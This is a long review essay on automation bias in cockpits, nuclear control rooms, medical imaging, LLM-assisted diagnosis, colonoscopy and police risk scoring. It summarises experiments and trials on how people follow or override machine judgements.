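Pilots' older shortcuts worked well with the cues outside the window. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) gives the example of deciding when to start a descent. A novice combines calculations with what she can see, while an experienced pilot looks out and recognises that the situation "looks right". Each cue is unreliable, but there are many, and pilots learn through practice to combine them.

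Each cockpit display gives a precise and highly reliable reading, but what the reading means may depend on the system's mode, and related information may be on another screen. Mosier argues that pilots therefore have to check that the displays agree with one another and with what should be happening. This requires deliberate analysis rather than a quick glance at a familiar pattern.

Investigators believe this kind of mistake led to the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The crew apparently intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, and the setting was "–33". But in the mode the aircraft was in, those digits meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the plane hit a mountain several miles short of the airport. In Rasmussen's terms, the digits characterised a normal approach but did not define one, because their meaning also depended on the mode.

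Mosier believes that many, if not most, errors of judgement in electronic cockpits come from missing an inconsistency like this one. She argues from known accidents and earlier research and doesn't give a count. Her argument depends on the displays being accurate. Even accurate displays can all point to a wrong answer if the deciding one is left out, like the inlet pressure in the invented plant.

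### Icing displays that report or command

Ice changes how an aircraft performs and responds to its controls, and a pilot on approach has little time to work out what is happening. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe research on a "smart icing system" that would combine readings from ordinary ice sensors with estimates of how the aircraft's behaviour had changed. The system would then operate the ice protection, keep the aircraft within safe limits and, in severe icing, adapt the flight controls. It would also have to keep the crew informed.

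*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared aids that tell pilots what is wrong with aids that tell them what to do about it. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had a status display, which reported the icing condition, nine had a command display, which told them how to respond, and nine had no aid. The study also varied the aid's accuracy, the pilot's familiarity with the type of icing, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

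Pilots with either display handled the icing better than unaided pilots when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information was particularly harmful with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

These results agree with the laboratory experiments in two ways. Commands did more harm than reports of a condition, which supports the idea that a machine selecting an action is riskier than one reporting a condition. But the reports also did harm, which supports the alternative view that people are at risk whenever a machine gives them a conclusion.

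The result for unfamiliar icing is a problem for designers because pilots need an aid most when they have no pattern of their own to recognise, which is also when they are least able to tell that the aid is wrong. Knowing how often the aid is right overall doesn't solve this. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), whose work involved a neural-network icing aid, observe in *Supporting trust calibration and the effective use of decision aids* that an overall reliability figure makes it hard for operators to decide whether to follow the advice in a particular case.

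### Turbine operators and the pause between steps

Operators at Swedish nuclear plants could choose how much help they got when starting a turbine, unlike the pilots in the icing experiment, for whom the researchers chose. In *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems in Control Room*, Andersson (2010) watched turbine operators from behind mirrored glass as they trained in an exact copy of their control room, and interviewed seven of them.

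The automatic turbine system takes the turbine from standstill to full power through a series of stable states. It carries out each order only if certain conditions in the plant are met. Operators used it in step or automatic mode, or did the work themselves in manual mode.

| Mode | What the operator does | Main advantage, according to operators | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Operates equipment from written procedures | Easy to see what each action does | More slips, and "tunnel vision" |
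| Step | Starts one automatic sequence, checks the result, then starts the next | Fast and accurate, with time to check | Faults are hard to trace, though easier than in automatic mode |
| Automatic | Starts the program and monitors it | The machine does the work quickly and accurately | Sequences run too fast to follow |

The operators preferred step mode. Before starting a sequence, they read the procedure to remind themselves what should happen. Afterwards, they used other sources, such as the panels on the control room wall, to check that it had. The system supplied the judgement that a step was complete, and the pause gave the operators time to test that judgement before anything else depended on it.

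An enforced wait was also associated with longer checking in one of the life-support experiments, but the turbine operators chose to wait. They had time to do so during a start-up, whereas an operator facing an emergency might choose differently.

When the automatic system failed, operators had to stop using it until they found the fault. Its display did not show enough of the process or the underlying logic to explain the failure, so they had to work out what had happened from wall panels, computers, printed tables and logic diagrams. They said this took a long time, and longer the more automation they had been using. Andersson regards losing track of the process as natural when working with reliable automation, because it makes sense for operators to spend their attention elsewhere. He therefore wants control systems to help operators catch up quickly after a failure as well as follow what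 is going on.

Some of the problems came from small design details. A lamp would flash when a condition briefly stopped being met. Operators who saw the flash would check the control room's event list, as they would for other systems, and find nothing there because the turbine system was not connected to it.

Another operator caused an emergency shutdown of the turbine during a test. He started a sequence without first pressing the button that showed which conditions were not met. Leaving an alarm unacknowledged did no immediate harm in the rest of the control room, so his habit was reasonable for the systems he used most. He used the turbine system too seldom to remember that it was different. Andersson notes that similar events also occurred in simulator training.

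Andersson reports no measurements of how quickly or accurately operators worked in each mode, and the operators may have been describing how they like to think they work. But he did observe them in training, and their complaints are specific enough for a designer to act on. The complaints also show that two systems with the same degree of automation could be very different to supervise if one logged its brief faults and the other didn't.

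### Machines that work the way the operator works

The turbine system goes through the start-up in an order that operators already know, and Andersson describes its display as a kind of built-in procedure. This probably makes it easier to supervise, because operators can predict the next step and notice if it doesn't happen. They might find it harder to follow a machine that reached the same result in an unfamiliar way, even if that way was better.

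Advice that matches an operator's usual method is easier to accept without checking. Suppose an air traffic controller normally separates two converging aircraft by turning the one behind. If a machine recommends this turn, she may accept it because she has checked it against the rest of the traffic or because she was about to do it anyway, and her acceptance looks the same in both cases. If she has missed a third aircraft and the machine's recommendation doesn't account for it either, the match will only make her more confident.

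The cooling AI without the inlet gauge is an extreme case because its judgements always match the veteran's. A designer could get much of the benefit with less of this risk by giving the AI the operator's terminology and sequence of steps, along with evidence she doesn't usually look at. When its judgement differed from hers, she could see the step where they first diverged.

### The challenge from licensed nuclear operators

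Jamieson and Skraaning, who have long run realistic simulator studies of process control, doubt that the laboratory trade-off applies to complex work. They were replying to David Kaber, who wants to keep and refine the levels used to describe automation. They cited the meta-analysis's four experiments with non-student participants and added one of their own, which they were preparing for publication. In their experiment, licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full simulator, with their procedures automated at four different levels.

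The figures below are rank correlations, which run from –1 to 1. A positive figure means the measure rose as the degree of automation rose, and 0 means no consistent relationship. A dash means Jamieson and Skraaning give no figure.

| Participants | Setting | Routine performance | Performance on returning to manual control | Awareness of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel outside their speciality | Commercial simulator | –0.816 | – | 0 |
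| Active-duty military personnel | Laboratory simulation of a future task | 0 | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | Medium-fidelity simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots, in Sarter and Schroeder's experiment | Full simulator | 1 | – | – |
| Licensed nuclear operators | Full simulator | 0 | – | 1 |

If the laboratory pattern held, the figures would be positive for routine performance and negative in the last two columns. Only the pilots' routine performance fits this pattern. The nuclear operators were more aware of the situation with more automation, the opposite of the prediction, and Jamieson and Skraaning report that this effect was large. The operators' workload did not change consistently, whereas it would have fallen under the laboratory pattern.

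A zero can mean either that automation had no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one, because the method treats two conditions as different only if the difference between them is statistically significant. With two groups of nine people, the group size in the icing experiment, a test at the conventional 5% significance level would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation only about one time in six, and a difference of a full standard deviation about half the time.

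The figures also describe the order of the results, not the size of the effect. With three levels of automation, for example, a correlation of –0.816 can mean that performance fell by any amount at one step and did not change significantly at the other. Jamieson and Skraaning used this method because the meta-analysis did, and they say they have lingering doubts about it.

The dashes matter even more, because the main warning from laboratory studies is that people do worse when automation fails, and four of the five rows have no figure for returning to manual control. The nuclear experiment is good evidence against the prediction that more automation always makes people less aware of the situation, but it doesn't show how well those operators would have coped if the automated procedures had failed.

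The pilots' row also omits the icing result that most resembles the laboratory findings. The figure of 1 covers routine performance, but the same pilots did worse than unaided pilots when the advice was inaccurate, especially when it was a command. This result may have been left out for good reason, since acting on wrong advice isn't the same as taking over manual control, but it is the more relevant result for a supervisor who receives a judgement from a machine.

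### Whether levels of automation are a useful idea

Jamieson and Skraaning don't think better data would settle the matter in favour of the laboratory predictions. They accept that these predictions may be valid for simple work that students can learn in a few hours. But they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. They suspect that the idea of a level of automation is faulty, because real control systems combine many devices that nobody can sensibly rank from less to more automated.

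They give examples of practitioners who tried the idea and gave it up. Several airlines wrote policies that defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy. After some experience, the airlines dropped the rigid levels because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off separately, in combinations that don't form a scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker whose technical group had discussed levels of automation over five or six meetings asked if anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes.

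Kaber agrees that individual experiments have given inconsistent results. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he defends the levels as a handy guide and the best that researchers can currently offer designers. He wants more detailed versions that predict better, and he cites the car industry's adoption of a standard scale for driving automation. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that more detail won't help if the concept is wrong, and that researchers will probably never have enough data to test such detailed models. They add that the driving scale leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both affect how a car moves.

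This is a strong objection to predicting an operator's performance from one number, but a weaker one to the narrower finding that people often follow a machine's wrong conclusion. Skilled pilots did so in the icing experiment, and their behaviour can be described without a scale of automation. The two sides might therefore agree about much of the evidence but disagree about whether levels of automation are a good way to summarise it.

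### What differs between laboratories and control rooms

Expertise, the most obvious difference, probably isn't enough to explain the nuclear result, since experienced pilots made errors with both the false messages and the icing displays. The automation's task may matter more. The nuclear operators' automation carried out procedures that crews know and can check against the written version. The icing aid supplied a judgement about conditions the pilot might never have met, so the pilot may have had nothing to compare it with.

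The turbine operators' comments suggest why awareness might even improve. They said that working through a procedure by hand could give them tunnel vision and leave little attention for the plant as a whole. If a machine takes over some of the steps, an operator may have more time to monitor the rest of the plant. Many laboratory tasks have less to monitor, so participants benefit less from the extra time. This explanation combines two separate studies, and nobody has tested it directly here, but it would account for awareness rising in one setting and falling in another.

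Control-room operators also work in crews. Andersson lists at least a shift supervisor, a reactor operator, a turbine operator and three field technicians for each reactor in the plants he studied. Colleagues can catch mistakes that a student working alone would miss, but a crew can also agree too easily, especially if everyone has read the same on-screen message.

While working on designs for highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning found that research on levels of automation gave them no useful guidance about crews. They needed to know whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or one that represented them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. In the invented plant, these choices could determine whether the AI's diagnosis reaches the field technician who knows that nobody cleaned the strainer this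 week.

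## Clinical experiments with doctors who receive an AI finding

Mistakes in reading medical images are often easier to identify than a plant operator's, because a biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually shows whether the patient had the disease. Researchers can therefore give specialists old images with known answers and count the mistakes they make with and without an AI.

Reading an image is also easier to divide into steps than running a plant. A radiologist checking a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, has to look at the right spot (search), recognise that something there is abnormal (identification), and choose whether to recall the patient for more tests (decision). Researchers who track her eyes with a camera can tell a cancer she never looked at from one she looked at and dismissed.

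AI products assist at different steps. Some mark a location on the image, which helps mainly with search. Others supply a category, a probability of disease or a full diagnosis, which all belong to identification. An AI that supplies a category can also nearly decide the action, as the diagnosis "pump failure" can in the invented plant. For example, radiologists report mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, and *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* points out that the scale's categories lead directly to recommendations about what to do next.

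### Mammography readers given the wrong category

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
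|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram had a suggestion, so these figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without one. Each gap probably reflects both help from the right suggestions and harm from the wrong ones. Still, the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice according to Inside Precision Medicine, misclassified more than half of the mammograms that had a wrong suggestion.

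*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these percentages to ordinary practice because the system was simulated and was wrong far more often than a real product should be. The percentages are better evidence that experience helps than of how often radiologists follow bad advice at work.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a smaller experiment that used a real AI's output. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues secretly moved 30% of the AI's categories up or down by one step. When six radiologists saw the AI's category before making their own decision, they followed the altered categories 36.1% of the time. The rate was 41.7% for the least experienced and 30.0% for the most experienced, but each of these groups had only two radiologists, so the gap could easily reflect differences between individuals.

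### How far experience protects

Experience gave stronger protection in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without an AI that sometimes marked a harmless feature. On scans that the AI falsely marked, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

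Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a similar pattern in a much larger dermatology experiment led by Orson Xu. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. When the AI was wrong, its explanations reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while the physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas novices treat it as part of the evidence. Even physicians deferred more if they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

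In the aneurysm study, the AI's mistake was a false positive. An experienced reader can examine the marked spot and recognise a harmless feature. It is much less clear that experience helps when the AI misses something, because the reader then has no marked spot to examine.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the British national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with an AI that marked suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included both kinds of AI mistake, with 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy women whose images it had marked.

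On the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% when they saw the AI's findings. Their long experience evidently did not prevent these misses. The AI's findings also included false marks on images of healthy women, but there the readers' median specificity (the share of women they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%.

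Both changes could also have appeared without any automation bias if readers had become less inclined to recall anyone in the second round, when they all used the AI. False marks with low suspicion scores may also have reassured readers. The system scored each mark from 0 to 100 and displayed those scoring 10 or more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's image with marks scoring only 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had wrongly flagged it on their own, but only two did so with the AI.

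*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) analyses records from a pulmonary embolism detector in hospital use. They fit the same asymmetry, as radiologists accepted the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones. In Meyer's terms, experienced doctors may control their compliance with a machine's alarms better than their reliance on it when it raises no alarm. But the very experienced readers in Dratsch's experiment did poorly with categories they could examine, so experience only partly protects against positive errors as well.

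### Where radiologists look

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one point) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers searched less when the AI failed to mark the right area. But fixations fell by only about 6%, while sensitivity nearly halved, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it. Similarly, some students in the life-support experiment opened the deciding reading without taking it in.

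An AI that is mostly right changes search in a more useful way. For *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 breast screening radiologists as they read 150 mammograms with and without an approved AI system. Half of the mammograms were from cancer cases. The AI marked suspicious regions and scored each from 1 to 100.

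| Average measure | Without AI | With AI | Clear evidence of a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | Yes |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds | Yes |
| Time before first looking at the cancer | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | No |
| Total reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds | No |

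The area under the curve is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen image with cancer as more suspicious than one without. Sensitivity also rose, from 81.7% to 87.2%, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance (P = 0.06).

With location marks, these radiologists' eyes reached the cancer no sooner but stayed on it longer, which suggests that the marks helped them mainly to recognise what they were seeing. *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports Gommers's own interpretation that low scores probably reassured readers and high scores prompted a second look.

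The radiologists also looked at less of the rest of the breast. This is efficient if the AI has marked everything important, but if it hasn't, they make fewer of the incidental glances that might have caught its mistake. Similarly, the veteran in the invented plant stops looking over the rest of her panel.

AI does not always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, readers who saw boxes around suspicious areas found the lesions sooner, but also covered more of the lungs and took longer overall. Designers therefore can't use the mammography results to predict how a different display will affect search.

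### Combining a probability with one's own reading

Agarwal and three colleagues (2023) tested how professional radiologists combined AI probabilities with their own reading. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which re-analyses their data, reports that the probabilities did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, although a probability seems less likely to mislead than a category because it includes the AI's uncertainty.

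The radiologists knew that the AI's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of patients given a 30% probability have the disease. Yet many overrode its confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own, according to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026).

Agarwal and colleagues attributed the result to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they ignored the overlap between its evidence and theirs. An example with invented numbers shows why the overlap matters. Suppose one patient in ten has a lung disease, and a certain shadow is six times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should multiply the odds by six, from 1:9 to 6:9, which is a probability of 40%. The AI detects the same shadow and also reports 40%. Its report adds no new evidence,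 so she should stay at 40%. If she treats it as separate evidence, she will multiply the odds by six again and reach 80%.

Now suppose the AI reports 80% because it has also detected a faint sign that she overlooked. She should move most of the way to 80%, but she will stay near 40% if she gives the AI too little weight. To avoid both errors, she needs to know what evidence the AI used that she didn't, and she can't tell that from a probability alone.

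Agarwal and colleagues recommended giving many cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI without a radiologist. This avoids the problem of combining two opinions, but then neither can catch the other's mistakes.

These radiologists trusted the AI too little, while those in Dratsch's experiment apparently trusted it too much. The two results are compatible, because Meyer and Kuchar's review found both errors in other tasks. In both cases, people fail to adjust their trust enough to the quality of the advice.

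A wrong estimate can also affect the decision without changing the diagnosis. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with trainee radiologists. In 19.4% of the cases where the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the trainee chose the right BI-RADS category, the trainee still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. On the decision ladder, these trainees identified the state of the system correctly but followed the AI on the task, which was how to manage the patient. Because their categories were correct, an audit of the categories alone would have missed the error.

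### Doctors with a language model's diagnosis

Language models supply a full diagnosis, often with reasons. An influential early trial, from 2024, found little benefit from them. Of 50 physicians, those who could use a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Later trials have mostly found larger gains. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, doctors diagnosed better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion, but doctors and AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone.

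*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically, and they could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's diagnostic recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

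Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

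The course evidently didn't fully protect the physicians from the flawed recommendations, but everyone took it, so the trial can't show whether it helped. It also can't show whether physicians given flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done alone, because no group worked without AI.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, either with no AI or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats. They did not alter the model's errors.

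| What GPT-4 supplied | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

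Only the step-by-step reasoning produced a clear gain. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such explanations help doctors spot the model's errors. But GPT-4 was also right more often in this format, so the radiologists had better diagnoses to follow. The difference from the single-diagnosis format was only one case in 20, so it probably explains only part of the advantage.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer of a system called CORA with the sources it cited, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% (95% confidence interval 67.0% to 74.5%) to 82.6% (80.0% to 85.2%). They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

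The physicians' reliance on CORA depended heavily on its citations. When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers were small, and the researchers didn't assign citations at random, so the wrong answers with apparent support may have been more plausible. Checking the sources was still sensible, since CORA was right more often when its citations supported its answer. But CORA had chosen the sources itself, so they were not an independent check.

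### Error rates and missing context

Reader studies need enough AI errors to measure their effect, so researchers usually add or select them. The AI's category was wrong for 30% of the test cases in Dratsch's experiment. Taib and colleagues chose a set in which the AI was wrong on 47%, and the physicians in the Pakistani trial were shown AI errors in half of their cases. Such studies can estimate how doctors respond to an error, but they provide little evidence of how much harm a system does in actual use.

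*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI made errors at its natural rate, in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). By the trial's strict definition, adopting the AI's error harmed the diagnosis in 12 readings (0.2%). That is one in ten of the AI's errors, a much lower rate than in the mammography experiments, even though rare errors might be expected to catch people off guard. The tasks are too different to show why the rate was lower.

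Cancer is also much rarer in real screening. Half of the images in the eye-tracking study showed cancer, whereas a researcher quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025) puts the figure at about 0.4% in North American screening and notes that readers miss more cancers as they become rarer. In ordinary screening, a radiologist who sees no AI marks therefore has two reasons to move on quickly: the AI found nothing, and she already expects no cancer. Reader studies with many cancers may underestimate the resulting risk of missed cancers.

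Doctors in experiments often lack information they would use at work. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) gave readers no earlier images or details about the patient. Spitzer's written cases averaged 55 words. A doctor who could compare this year's mammogram with the last one, or ask the patient another question, would have an independent check on the AI. Experiments without such checks may exaggerate how easily doctors go along with the AI's mistakes.

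They may also make the AI look better than it would be in a clinic by giving it carefully chosen images. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, whose choices of view, pressure and focus affect the image the AI receives. The accuracy of the operators' biopsy recommendations was 69.8% before they saw the AI's output and 69.2% afterwards. An operator's mistake in scanning can cause the AI to make a mistake too, and its agreement with her is then weak evidence that she is right.

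Doctors also differ greatly in how they respond to AI, which an average doesn't show. In Chanda's experiment, 37 physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Radiologists in the pulmonary embolism records also differed substantially in how they used the AI. A hospital therefore can't assume that its doctors will respond like the average participant. These sessions were also too short to show whether doctors lose skill. Researchers have looked for skill loss in colonoscopy by testing doctors after AI is withdrawn.

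### A screening programme that divides the reading

The Swedish MASAI trial compared two ways of running a breast screening programme. In standard screening, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In the AI-supported arm, an AI first scored the mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. On the decision ladder, it therefore supplied observations and made a decision about resources, namely how many radiologists would read each woman's mammograms.

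*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
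|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval) | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it did. It did not establish that interval cancers fell, because the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which reports fewer missed cancers, therefore overstates the result. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (P = 0.031), and the university also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

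Sensitivity here is the share of cancers that screening caught, out of all those found at screening or in the interval afterwards. The percentages and the counts of interval cancers (82 with AI and 93 without) imply that screening caught about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing and would not have caused symptoms within two years, so the benefit to the women could be smaller than the rise in sensitivity suggests.

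A programme can improve in this way even if its radiologists sometimes follow the AI's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 women have cancer and the AI marks 900 of the cancers. With the marks, radiologists find 84% of those instead of 74%, which is 90 more. On the 100 that the AI misses, suppose their sensitivity drops from 71% to 39%, as it did in Taib's experiment, so they find 32 fewer. Overall, they find 58 more cancers. Apart from the drop in Taib's experiment, the figures in this example are invented.

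| Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 900 that the AI marks | 666 | 756 |
| 100 that the AI misses | 71 | 39 |
| All 1,000 | 737 | 795 |

The programme finds 58 more cancers overall, although radiologists miss 32 that they would have caught without the AI. At these rates, it would find more cancers than radiologists working alone as long as the AI missed fewer than about 24% of cancers.

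The risk score can also help in a way that doesn't depend on how radiologists respond to advice, by sending the second reader to the images most likely to show cancer, where a second reading is most useful. For the other images, the AI in effect replaces the second reader. This adds few missed cancers if the AI and the remaining radiologist tend to miss different ones, but it adds more if the radiologist reads less carefully because the AI has marked nothing, since both will then miss the same cancers.

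The trial's outcomes can't show how often that happened, because they don't distinguish between radiologists who overlooked an interval cancer, those who saw it and trusted the low score, and those who had nothing visible to find. They also can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the risk score, because the AI-supported arm had both. To learn that, researchers would have to apply Chanda and colleagues' method to images from ordinary screening, recording what each radiologist concluded before and after seeing the AI's output.

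## Records of systems in daily use and accident investigations

Hospitals, police forces and software companies keep records of how people use machine judgements outside experiments. These records cover machines that make errors at their natural rate and people who have had time to form habits. Accident investigators study far fewer cases but in much more depth, using instrument logs and testimony.

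### Colonoscopies without the AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can analyse the camera's video and mark suspected growths on the screen. The AI helps mainly with the observation step of the decision ladder, and the doctor still has to decide what each growth is and whether to remove it.

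*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how well endoscopists performed without AI once they had become used to it. At four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021, the researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists did without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they did without it in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

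| Period | Colonoscopies without AI | Colonoscopies with an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After the AI arrived | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused the whole fall, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found.

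This fits Bainbridge's prediction of lost skill, but three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to seeing marks on the screen might search less actively on days when there are none. A reminder might quickly restore the habit of searching actively, whereas a lost skill would need practice. The detection rate doesn't show which of the two happened.

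The fall may also have had nothing to do with the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so the season, a longer trend or a different mix of patients could explain the result. Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, reports that colonoscopies were randomly assigned after the AI arrived. This would have stopped doctors from saving the easy cases for days without AI, but it doesn't make the later patients comparable with the earlier ones.

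The effect of age indicates how much the mix of patients would have to change to explain the fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. If doctors find adenomas in 15% of younger patients, those odds imply a rate of about 39% in older ones. The share of older patients would then have to drop from 56% to 31% to produce the whole fall. That would be a very large change between neighbouring three-month periods, and the researchers' statistical analysis already allowed for age and sex. A single unrecorded difference would have to affect detection about as strongly as age and change about as much, though several smaller differences could combine to have the same effect.

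The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, as reassuring. The Polish result therefore gives hospitals a reason to measure how doctors perform without AI, but it doesn't settle how much skill they lose. A hospital that tracks only its overall detection rate could easily miss a decline in that skill, because the AI would keep the rate up until it failed or missed an adenoma itself.

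### Agreement with a police risk score

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that someone who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. Officers can override its score, but an external audit reportedly found that they kept it in 95% of cases.

Frequent agreement with the system may reflect automation bias, but officers who checked every case carefully might agree with a good system just as often. Suppose two police forces each handle 1,000 cases with a system that gives the right risk level in 940 of them, and officers in each force change 50 scores. In the first force, officers assess each case and mostly change scores that were wrong, while in the second they change scores roughly at random.

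| Force | Wrong scores changed | Right scores changed | Agreement with the system | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers assess each case | 45 of 60 | 5 of 940 | 95% | 20 |
| Officers change scores at random | 3 of 60 | 47 of 940 | 95% | 104 |

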